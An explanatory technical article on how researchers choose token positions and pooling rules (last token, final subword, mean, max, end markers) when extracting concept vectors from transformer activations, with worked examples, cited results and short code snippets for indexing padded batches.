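# Choosing token positions and pooling when extracting concept representations from transformers

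## What is extracted, and the choice that has to be made

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, before it predicts what comes next. To find out whether a concept such as sadness, legal phrasing or an inclination to refuse plays a part in that computation, researchers run many texts through the model, take one vector from each, and compare the vectors from texts that have the concept with those from texts that lack it. They use the comparison to build a detector for the concept, or to find a direction that they can add back into the model to change what it writes.

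A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, has a vector for every token (often less than a word) at every layer, rather than a single vector for the whole text. The readout is the rule that turns these vectors into the one under study. Agarwal (2026) points out in *PoolBench*, a benchmark of 19 readouts, that published work typically tries only one, so nobody can tell how much of a result came from the readout and how much from the dataset or the layer.

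*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers that find concepts inside models and use them to control behaviour. Many of these papers read a single position: the last token, an end-of-sequence token, the token that contains an answer, or the token that mentions the concept. Others average over all tokens. The survey treats token position as a setting on a par with the layer and the component of the layer, and notes that one can choose all three by testing which works best. Such testing only helps once "best" is defined, and it has at least three possible definitions.

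### One vector for every token

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into several pieces, called subwords. Suppose a user writes to a chat model, "My harpsichord sounds awful." Before the model receives this sentence, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed frame of marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. The split below is illustrative; real tokenizers cut differently, and real templates often contain more markers.

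| Position | Token | Part of the message its vector can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start token | none |
| 2 | marker that opens the user's turn | none |
| 3 | My | My |
| 4 | harp | My harp |
| 5 | sich | My harpsich |
| 6 | ord | My harpsichord |
| 7 | sounds | My harpsichord sounds |
| 8 | awful | My harpsichord sounds awful |
| 9 | . | the whole message |
| 10 | marker that ends the user's turn | the whole message |
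| 11 | marker that opens the reply | the whole message |

Each token starts out as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. The layers then revise it one after another. In a decoder-only model, the kind that generates text from left to right, each layer makes two additions to the vector $h_t$ at position $t$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the steps, which in slightly simplified notation are

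$$m_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_t^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_t^{\ell} = m_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(m_t^{\ell}).$$

The first addition comes from attention, the only place where tokens exchange information. The second comes from a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Because layers only add to the vector, its value after any layer is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

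The list inside the attention term stops at $t$. That is the causal mask: a token can draw on earlier tokens and on itself, never on later ones. Its consequences in the example are quite literal. The vector at position 4 comes from "My harp" and would be the same, number for number, if the user had gone on to complain about a harp. No vector before position 8 can reflect the complaint, since "awful" has not yet arrived. Positions 1 and 2 come before anything the user wrote, so their vectors are identical in every prompt that uses this template. When Agarwal tried reading the first token, the resulting detectors did no better than a coin toss, as they should. (A second rule, which the benchmark defines by the same formula, scored well above chance. Both cannot have read the start token, so one of the two presumably read something else.)

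Attention can, however, copy information forward, from the residual stream of one token into that of a later token. Elhage and colleagues suspect that a token's stream often has space reserved for information about other tokens. The vector at the full stop can therefore contain information about the words before it, which is why it makes sense to read position 9 or 11 to learn about harpsichords or complaints.

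### Recording the vectors

Researchers access the residual stream by attaching a hook to the model. A hook is a small function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network produces its output, and it can save or replace that output. TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work, names every place where a hook can be attached (described in its manual, *The Hook System*), so a single line of code can save the residual stream after one layer. For a text of $T$ tokens, the result is a matrix with $T$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream.

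The matrices add up to a lot of data. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026), for example, used Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers and a width of 5,376.

The hooks recorded 63 matrices for each text, one for the embeddings and one for the output of each of the 62 layers. An eleven-token text therefore produces 693 vectors of 5,376 numbers each, or about 3.7 million numbers, which have to be reduced to a single vector of 5,376.

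It is easy to save the wrong activations. A hook on a whole layer records the residual stream, but a hook on the attention part alone records only what attention will add to it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) saves both. The Hugging Face software can also return all layers at once, but the numbering is easy to misread. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that, for Llama and Qwen2 models, entry 0 is the embedding and the last entry has passed through a final rescaling that the others have not. When texts of unequal length go through the model together, the software pads the short ones with dummy tokens. If the padding is on the right, the "last token" of a short text is a dummy token, so the same study pads on the left.

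### Readouts as weighted sums

With the layer fixed, nearly every readout in use has the form

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,h_t ,$$

where $x$ is the text, $h_t$ the vector at position $t$ and $w_t$ the weight it receives. The readouts differ only in their weights.

| Readout | Positions in the example | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 11, or 9 if only the user's words count | 1 there, 0 elsewhere |
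| Final subword of "harpsichord" | 6 | 1 there, 0 elsewhere |
| Template position | 10 or 11 | 1 there, 0 elsewhere |
| Mean pooling, all tokens | 1 to 11 | 1/11 each |
| Mean pooling, message only | 3 to 9 | 1/7 each |
| Computed weights | any | set by a formula or by training |

The first row is ambiguous. In a chat template, the last token of the prompt is a marker, while the last token of the user's text is a full stop, so two papers that both report a last-token readout may have used quite different vectors. The mean over the message includes seven vectors, five of which come before the word "awful" and so cannot reflect it.

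One rule for computing weights in Agarwal's benchmark uses the attention each token receives, averaged over the layer's attention heads. This can give a large weight to the start token, which often receives much attention but contributes little content. Another rule divides each vector by its length before averaging, so that tokens with large vectors don't dominate. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) puts a concept in front of a fixed sentence and reads the positions after it. Each position's weight depends on how closely its vectors agreed with reference vectors for 300 calibration concepts, and positions that disagreed get zero weight.

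Writing out the weights also shows when two rules are nearly the same. Agarwal's "hierarchical" pooling cuts a text into four consecutive chunks, averages within each, and averages the four results. For the eleven tokens above, the chunks have three, three, three and two tokens, so the first nine tokens each get a weight of 1/12 and the last two each get 1/8. For a text of 400 tokens, every weight is 1/400, so the rule is identical to mean pooling.

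Weighted sums have a convenient property. If $v$ is a direction and the weights do not depend on it, then

$$v\cdot\phi(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(v\cdot h_t),$$

so scoring every token and averaging the scores gives the same number as averaging the vectors and scoring once. Max pooling breaks this. In one version, which *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes, the readout keeps the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens. The first coordinate may then come from "harp" and the second from "awful", and the assembled vector is in general no weighted sum of token vectors at all. The other version scores every token with a detector and keeps the highest score; *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests it as the scoring rule of AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. One could call this a weight of 1 on the winning token, but the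 winner depends on the detector, so the readout does not exist until somebody has built one.

### Three things called a concept

Wehner and colleagues define a concept as any feature that humans can understand, and their examples include entities, pieces of knowledge, behaviours and personality traits. This broad definition suits a survey, but it combines at least three kinds of concept that need to be distinguished when choosing a token position.

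The concept may be the meaning of a word or entity, such as the fact that a harpsichord is a keyboard instrument. In the example, the word is complete at position 6, and the model may or may not carry its meaning to later positions. The concept may also be a property of the passage, such as its tone, sentiment or truth. The complaint in the example depends on "awful", but a bureaucratic tone may build up over a whole page without depending on any one word. A third kind of concept is a disposition of the model, meaning what it is about to do, such as commiserate, offer advice on tuning or refuse. This concerns the reply more than the message, so the natural place to look is position 11, where the reply begins.

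There is some evidence that the distinction matters. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which follows concepts from layer to layer, cites a result by Zhao and colleagues (2025) on two easily confused concepts. Whether a request is harmful, a property of the passage, shows at the last token of the instruction, while whether the model will refuse, a disposition, shows at the last token after the instruction. In the example, these would be positions 9 and 11. *The Concept Allocation Zone* uses one fixed position throughout and says that its results may not carry over to concepts represented at other positions.

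However, the best token position or pooling method can differ even among concepts of the same kind. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content and max pooling for social and governance content, although all three are properties of passages.

### From vectors to a concept direction

Once each text has its vector, two simple methods produce a concept direction, a vector along which texts with and without the concept differ. The mean difference subtracts the average vector of the negative texts from that of the positive texts:

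$$v=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{x\in X_+}\phi(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{x\in X_-}\phi(x).$$

Here $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the two sets of texts, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are their sizes. A linear probe is a classifier that learns a vector $a$ and a constant $b$ so that $a\cdot\phi(x)+b$ is high for positive texts and low for negative ones. The vector $a$ then serves as the direction. It can differ from the direction of the mean difference, because the probe is trained only to tell the texts apart, while the mean difference includes everything that differs on average, including accidents of the dataset. Adding the mean difference to the average negative vector gives exactly the average positive one, whereas a probe's vector gives the direction but not how far to move along it, as Wehner and colleagues report from work by Im and Li.

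*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) built both kinds of direction from 243 positive and 243 neutral completions per concept, without first pooling within each text. It treated the vector at every position that predicts a completion token as a separate example, so longer completions supplied more examples.

### Three tests of a readout

The most common test measures how well a probe detects the concept in texts it has not seen. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two positive texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative texts score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC does not require a cut-off between "yes" and "no". Agarwal trained on four fifths of 1,400 texts per concept, scored the remaining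 fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth held out until every text had been scored. If the positive and negative texts differ in topic or length, a probe can score well by detecting that difference instead of the concept. For seven of the 17 concepts, the benchmark's negative texts are therefore the positive passages rewritten without the words that mark the concept, and the two texts in each pair differ in length by at most 25 tokens.

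A different test needs no labels. It asks whether texts that lie close together under the readout also belong together by some outside standard. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave a language model 1,024 image captions and compared its vectors with those that a vision model produced for the images. The two sets of vectors live in different spaces, so nobody can compare them directly. What one can compare is two tables of similarities: $K$, which lists how similar each caption is to every other, and $L$, which does the same for the images. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) first centres both tables, so that a general tendency for everything to look alike drops out, and then computes what amounts to a correlation between them:

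$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle \tilde K,\tilde L\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle \tilde K,\tilde K\rangle\,\langle \tilde L,\tilde L\rangle}} .$$

The tildes mark the centred tables, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The score rises if the harpsichord caption's vector is close to the piano caption's and the vision model also represents the two pictures similarly. Ordinary CKA is known to run high when the vectors have many coordinates and there are few texts, even if the vectors are random. Wang and colleagues saw it rise when they shuffled captions and images, which should have destroyed any agreement. They use a corrected version that ignores each item's similarity to itself and centres the tables differently. Even the corrected version gives only one score for a whole collection, so it doesn't show whether a readout captured any particular concept.

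Steering adds the direction back into the model. The experimenter replaces $h_t$ by $h_t+\alpha v$ while the model generates text, with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and checks whether the concept appears more often in the output. Agarwal counts the tokens that a separate classifier assigns to the concept, subtracts the count without steering and divides by the length of the output. Another measure checks whether a neighbouring concept also became more frequent. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) held the data and the learning method fixed on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that changing only the token it read made a very large difference to how well 512 concepts could be steered. Steering tests the readout only indirectly, through the direction built from it, so a poor result may equally come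 from the layer or from a badly chosen $\alpha$.

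## Reading the last token

The last-token readout keeps only the vector at the final position of a text. It takes one line of code, which surely explains some of its popularity, but there is also a serious argument for it.

### The argument from the causal mask

Because of the causal mask, the last position is the only one whose vector can depend on the whole text.

Older encoder models such as BERT did not have this constraint. Their attention runs in both directions, so researchers could put a special summary token in front of the text and read that. This fails in a decoder because the causal mask prevents a token from attending to anything after it, so a token in front of the text has the same vector for every text. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to classify texts and compared several readouts by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The last token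 scored 0.853 on one dataset and 0.866 on the other, while a trainable token in front of the text scored 0.301 and 0.000. The paper attributes these low scores to short training, but the causal mask is a simpler explanation, and longer training would not have helped.

Another argument for reading the last token is that the model predicts the next token from the last vector alone. Anything in the text that affects the prediction has to reach the last position by the end of the final layer. A concept that shapes the continuation, such as a hostile tone, should therefore leave some trace there.

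Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a formal version of the claim that the last vector retains the text. Take a decoder with randomly initialised weights and train it for any finite number of gradient steps. Under mild conditions, two different prompts then have different last-token vectors with probability one. The proof considers the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights $\theta$:

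$$D(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $r(s;\theta)$ is the last-token vector of prompt $s$. The network's components are analytic (very smooth) functions, so $D$ is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights almost never land in it. $D$ is not zero everywhere if at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors. Making one attention head attend from the last position to the place where the prompts first differ is enough to do this. The rest of the proof shows that gradient steps don't move the weights into the thin set either. In billions of comparisons across six trained models, no two prompts had the same vector.

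The theorem is less useful for extracting concepts than it seems, because it counts two vectors as different even if they differ only in the ninth decimal place. It doesn't guarantee that a concept moves the vector in a consistent direction, or far enough to stand out from everything else that varies between texts, and a mean difference or a linear probe needs both. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly, but it needs the vectors at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work.

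### How earlier content reaches the last position

Attention does the gathering. In each attention head, the last token produces a query vector $q_T$, and every token $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, all computed from the residual stream. The head's output at the last position, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write it in *LLM-based Embeddings*, is

$$z_T=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\alpha_j v_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(q_T\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\exp(q_T\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})},$$

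where $d_h$ is the width of the head. A matrix then maps the outputs of all heads back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the last token's vector.

Suppose the model is processing the full stop of "My harpsichord sounds awful.", position 9 in the earlier example, and that in one head the scaled product of query and key is 3 for "awful", 2 for "ord" and 0 for the other seven tokens. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1 for each of the other seven, which add up to 34.5. The weights are therefore 0.58 for "awful", 0.21 for "ord" and 0.03 for each of the others, so the full stop receives mostly the value vector of "awful". Other heads may give more weight to other tokens, and the next layer repeats the process with vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens.

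The last-token readout is therefore a kind of weighted average too, repeated over heads and layers with further processing in between. The model computes the weights, which training has shaped for predicting the next token. Zhang and colleagues took value vectors from Llama-2-7B, weighted them by the last token's attention, and tested the result on 14 tasks such as clustering and search. The average score was 32.27 for the text alone and 51.98 when the text was placed inside a prompt ending in "means in one word". With equal weights for all tokens, the prompt made almost no difference (52.25 without it, 51.67 with it). The prompt therefore improved the last token's attention weights and left the value vectors about as useful as before.

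### Content at full stops and commas

Several groups have looked for the places where models collect content, and since 2023 they have repeatedly found it at punctuation.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used patching, which means saving a vector from the model's run on one prompt and inserting it at the same position while the model processes a slightly different prompt. One prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the other had Toronto instead of Chicago. In LLaMA-2-13B, patching changed the model's answer when applied at the city's name, at "Canada" and the full stop after it, or at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write TRUE or FALSE. "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so their vectors must contain some information about the statement as a whole.

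Marks and Tegmark then altered those vectors by adding the mean difference between true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, at the last word and full stop of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement as confidently as a true one, the result was 0.85. Subtracting the difference from true statements gave 0.97. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, however, patching showed the summary at the full stop for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

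Commas can play the same role for sentiment, as Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and measured whether it predicted that one of them would feel excited or nervous at a gala. They then swapped in value vectors from a story with the preferences reversed, and kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not shift attention to other tokens. Swapping whole phrases such as "John hates parties", including the commas, reduced the model's lean towards the right answer by 75%. Swapping the words but not the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the two commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced it by 37%.

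In a version with full stops after the preferences, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text before the question. The more text they inserted, the larger the effect of the full stops relative to that of the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no inserted text, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18, and 1.15 with 22.

They also tested real film reviews, using only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. When they removed the sentiment direction from every token, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. When they removed it only from the commas, accuracy fell to 82%, which is nearly half the total loss. The commas had a smaller share of the effect on the margin by which the model favoured the right answer. That margin fell by 71% when they removed the direction from every token and by 18% when they removed it only from the commas. Removing random directions changed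 both measures by less than 1%.

Later studies measured how much of the preceding text one can recover from a single token. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a copy of each model to reconstruct that text from one token's vectors. Reconstruction was easiest from punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and nouns and adjectives were among the hardest tokens to use. Determiners rarely end a sentence, so sentence boundaries cannot fully explain this result. Perhaps tokens with little meaning of their own leave more room for context. In the same study, deleting punctuation from the input lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.430 to 0.419 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 0.388 to 0.359 on a test with long documents. This is weaker evidence, because text without punctuation is also harder to parse.

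McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstructed sentences from the full stop's vector at a single layer in seven models. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", their decoders made no errors at any layer they tried, including the first. With only word-for-word matches counted, the decoders typically recovered more than 85% of short noun lists and more than half of the sentences with varied grammar. But the sentences came from a small vocabulary, and the decoders were separate six-layer transformers. As McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, the decoders' success doesn't show that the language models use the information they recovered.

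In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested directly which token vectors models use. They trained three models to answer simple logic questions with True, False or Unknown, then set chosen vectors to zero. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the answers depended on the vectors at full stops and question marks, and those vectors alone were enough to produce them. The same was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma. The GPT-2 result should be discounted somewhat because the sample prompt ends in a question mark. If the model answers from that position, the vector there is bound to be enough in the late layers.

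A full stop often holds much of the information in its sentence, and some models use that information. This favours reading the last token when the text is a single sentence. In a longer passage, the last token may miss information stored earlier. In the stories about parties, information about John's preference stayed at a comma until the model used it at a later token. A model that can attend to every earlier comma doesn't need to copy all the information stored there into the final full stop.

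### The pull of the next token

To predict the next token, the model compares its final-layer vector at the last token with an output vector for each item in its vocabulary. Training moves that final-layer vector towards the output vector of the token that followed and away from the others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two sentences, one ending with somebody saying that a company merger was "done" and the other with somebody saying the same of a patient's operation. At the token before "done", the two sentences' vectors may be close together because the model is making nearly the same prediction in both, although the sentences have little else in common.

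This argument is strongest for the final layer, but researchers who look for concepts usually read earlier ones. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, used layer 15 of the 40 in LLaMA-2-13B. Even there, the vector includes the identity of the token it is read from. When Marks and Tegmark read the last word instead of the full stop, the main differences between vectors sometimes reflected that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. The vector at a full stop includes that token's identity too. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) catalogues features, which are directions that a second network has learned to pick out of a model's vectors, and the labels of several describe little more than a full stop at the end of a sentence.

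A vector from the middle of a sentence with unfinished grammar also contains information about what is still missing, whatever concept the researcher wants to extract. In "Which book did she say that he read?", for example, "which book" is the object of "read", which comes only at the end. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) learned interventions on such dependencies in one-clause sentences and applied them, position by position, to sentences with two clauses. The interventions had less effect at the first verb ("say" in this example), then became more effective over the following words, as the sentence approached a position the phrase could fill.

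### One passage, three endings

Suppose the concept is complaint and the passage is "The tuner charged us double, and my harpsichord still sounds awful." The vector from a last-token readout depends on where the text stops.

| Text stops after | Passage it can draw on | State of the grammar | Likely next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the full stop | all of it | complete | the first word of a new sentence |
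| "still" | everything before "sounds awful" | a clause without its verb | "sounds", "needs", "won't" |
| an end marker | all of it | complete | depends on how developers trained the model |

All three vectors may reflect the complaint, since the tuner's bill comes early. They will differ in many other ways, and these differences can end up in the concept direction. To see how, treat each vector as a sum $c+e$, where $c$ comes from the content of the passage and $e$ from the way it ends. (Real vectors don't divide so neatly.) Let a share $p_+$ of the positive texts and a share $p_-$ of the negative texts end in a full stop, while the rest stop mid-sentence. The mean difference is then

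$$v=(\bar c_+-\bar c_-)+(p_+-p_-)(e_{\text{stop}}-e_{\text{cut}}).$$

If 90% of the complaints end in a full stop but only 40% of the neutral texts do, perhaps because somebody cut the neutral texts to a fixed length, the "complaint" direction will include half the difference between the average activations on final full stops and on other final tokens. A probe can also use this difference, and its AUROC will look good on held-out texts from the same dataset because they have the same imbalance.

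### End markers before and after embedding training

A base model has only learned to continue text, so there is little reason to expect a summary at the end marker, even though the marker seems like a natural place for one. It comes after the whole text and, unlike a full stop, occurs only once.

Developers commonly train base models on documents joined end to end, with a marker between them. The model is trained to predict the marker from the full stop before it, so it learns to recognise that a text is over. It is then trained to predict the first token of the next document from the marker, but that document is usually unrelated to the one before. Attention can still carry content from the earlier document to the marker, but training does almost nothing to encourage this.

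Text-embedding models are different. Their developers take a decoder and train it further, so that one vector per text is good enough for search or clustering. They often use a contrastive loss. The version in *Causal2Vec* (2025) simplifies to

$$\mathcal L=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{(s_j-s_+)/\tau}\Bigr).$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity between the vectors of a text and a related text, $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the text's similarities to $N$ unrelated texts, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. If the developers compute these similarities from the vectors at the end markers, the loss falls only when those vectors contain what related texts have in common. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026), which builds a recommendation system this way, calls the end marker a common choice and finds that it worked better than the mean.

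*Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after such training. Without that training, reading an appended end marker instead of the ordinary last token lowered scores on 21 English clustering datasets from 33.2% to 23.4% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 28.9% to 22.8% for Qwen3-0.6B.

Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was trained on 150 million text pairs in its first stage, with the end marker as the readout. It averaged 52.95% on eight clustering datasets. The 22.8 figure comes from a different collection, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of training. A better comparison is Roth and colleagues' Llama-3.2-1B, which averaged 53.42% on the same eight datasets after a short contrastive training that used the ordinary last token instead of an end marker. The end marker therefore seems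 to have no special capacity for summaries, which form at whichever position is used to compute the loss.

*Text2Token* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its training method worked better with the last token, while LLM2Vec, another method for turning decoders into embedding models, worked better with the mean. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) examined the tokens a model produced after reading "Why is it so hard to track down this card?" Before contrastive training, they were often generic. Afterwards, the early ones included "why", "hard" and "card".

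Even a trained end marker may summarise a text unevenly. *Causal2Vec* cites evidence that the marker's vector depends heavily on tokens near the end, which can bias the representation of long texts. Success with an embedding model's end marker is little evidence that the same token will work in the base or chat model a researcher wants to study.

### The padding error

Many scripts select the last token with index −1, which in Python means the final element. If the software pads the shorter texts in a batch with filler tokens on the right, index −1 selects a real token only for the longest text. For the others it selects filler, which can spoil the readout without producing an error message.

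If a batch contains the 11-token harpsichord prompt and a 7-token prompt, the array has positions 0 to 10, because Python indexing starts at 0.

| Filler on the | Short text occupies | Index −1 reads | Correct index |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0 to 6 | filler | 6 |
| left | 4 to 10 | the last real token | 10 |

The tokenizer also returns an attention mask, a row of numbers with 1 for every real token and 0 for filler. With filler on the right, the correct index is the sum of the mask minus one, here 7 − 1 = 6. With filler on the left, the same formula would also give 6, which is only the third token of the short text. The following lines work for both:

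```
positions = torch.arange(attention_mask.shape[1])
last = (attention_mask * positions).max(dim=1).values
vectors = hidden[torch.arange(len(last)), last]
```

Multiplying the attention mask by the position indices sets every padding position to zero, so the largest value in the result is the index of the last real token.

The mistake is easy to miss because filler on the right can attend to the text before it, so a probe trained on the filler vectors may still do moderately well. A simple check is to run the same text alone and then in a batch with a longer one. Its vector should be the same both times, apart from rounding.

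Many tokenizers have no separate padding token, so users often pad with the end-of-sequence token. If a script then reads a padding position by mistake, it can look like an intentional read of the end-of-sequence token. Searching for the first end-of-sequence token is also an unreliable way to find the end of the text, because in a chat prompt the search may stop after the first turn.

### Fixing the ending

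Even if most of these objections hold, researchers can keep using the last token and change the texts instead. If all texts end the same way, then $p_+=p_-$ in the formula above and the ending drops out of the mean difference. Cutting each text back to its last full stop is enough, as is adding the same closing words to every text. Chat templates do the latter automatically.

Giving every text the same ending removes unwanted variation, but the last position will represent the concept only if the next token depends on that concept. Roth and colleagues tried several endings with Llama-3.2-1B, whose last token had scored 33.2% on clustering. The score rose to 46.8% when they put the text inside a sentence that ended in "belongs to the following cluster", and fell to 30.8% when they asked which cluster the text belonged to and ended with a question mark. Each ending was the same for every text,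 so a shared ending alone cannot explain the gain. One possible reason is that a cluster's name is the obvious way to continue the unfinished sentence, while the model can start its answer to a question in many ways.

The remedy does not work for every model or task. The cluster ending raised Qwen3-0.6B's score only from 28.9% to 30.7%, but it raised Qwen3-4B's from 28.3% to 46.3%. On Zhang and colleagues' 14 tasks, the "one word" prompt raised the average score of Llama-2-7B's last token from 33.05 to 43.55, but lowered its score on one task from 47.01 to 26.08. *ReverseEOL* (2026) found that the last token beat the mean when the prompt required a single word, and attributes this to the prompt condensing the meaning into that position.

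The experimenter has to decide in advance what the prompt should make the model collect. A prompt about clusters favours the topic of a text and may leave out its tone. The extracted vector may also represent the model's answer instead of the concept. Marks and Tegmark found that the model's output layer translated vectors from the end of the "This statement is:" prompt directly into words such as "true". A direction taken from there might detect true statements only because it detects that the model is about to write TRUE. They therefore took their truth directions from the full stop at the end of the statement, with no question after it.

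## Reading the final piece of the word that names the concept

If the concept is the meaning of a word or name, a researcher can use the final-subword readout, which takes the vector at its last piece regardless of how the text ends. For "harpsichord" in the earlier example, this is the piece "ord" at position 6.

The causal mask requires reading the last piece, because only at "ord" can the model combine all three. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about "The Space Needle". At "Space", the text could still continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model can't yet retrieve information about Seattle. The paper also notes exceptions, since a model that has seen "The", "E" and "iff" may already predict the Eiffel Tower. In encoders such as BERT, every piece can draw on the whole word, so researchers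 had to find out by experiment whether to read the first piece, the last or an average.

Finding the right position takes a little care, because the number of pieces varies from word to word and from tokenizer to tokenizer. Many tokenizers can report where in the text each token starts and ends:

```
enc = tokenizer(text, return_offsets_mapping=True)
end = text.index(word) + len(word)
pos = max(i for i, (a, b) in enumerate(enc["offset_mapping"])
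          if a < b and a < end)
```

The last line picks the final token that begins before the word is over, and skips special tokens, which have length zero.

### How early layers assemble a word

The mask only shows that the last piece could hold the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether it does. They took 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into two to four pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping first pieces first and last pieces last. A four-nearest-neighbour classifier labelled each final piece's vector as word or nonword. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers but reached 89% by layer 13. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, it reached only 61%. Those pieces also follow their predecessors in ordinary text, so familiarity with common sequences of pieces cannot explain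 the result at the last piece.

Identifying a particular word takes much more than telling words from nonwords. Kaplan and colleagues therefore split words that normally form a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. At layer 15, the original word's embedding was the nearest in more than 80% of cases. With typos instead of clean splits, the figure was about 40%.

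Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, the experimenters replaced X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" with the vector from the word's last piece. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector in training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the correct word. If a concept's name is one of these, its last piece may hold no usable representation of the whole word, or it may hold one that the model cannot spell out.

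Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the assembly, again in Llama-2-7B. They measured how closely the late-layer vector at the last piece of a split word matches the vector for the unsplit word. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) is 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so any difference between them at that position must have arrived through attention. When they copied the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the vector moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this one patch closed 53% of the gap.

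They also built pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food". For these pairs, the same patch closed 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the information already there. Kaplan and colleagues had reached a similar account by removing the few feed-forward updates that matched the full word. The share of split words they could identify fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates changed little.

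The choice of layer depends on how soon the model finishes assembling the word. Counting layers from zero, Busigin and Pinter found that four fifths of the gap had closed by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. Across twelve models, the process took one to five layers in those that use rotary position encoding, such as Llama, and five to ten in those that learn a vector for each absolute position. A final-subword readout from the first layer or two may therefore capture little beyond the meaning of "ord".

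Assembly can also fail depending on where the word is split. The model can assemble "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" but not from "advance" and "d". In the second case it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word. A mean difference between successful and failed splits at layer 2 distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.94. However, all these words were split artificially, and Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same process applies to rare words and proper names, which have no single-token form.

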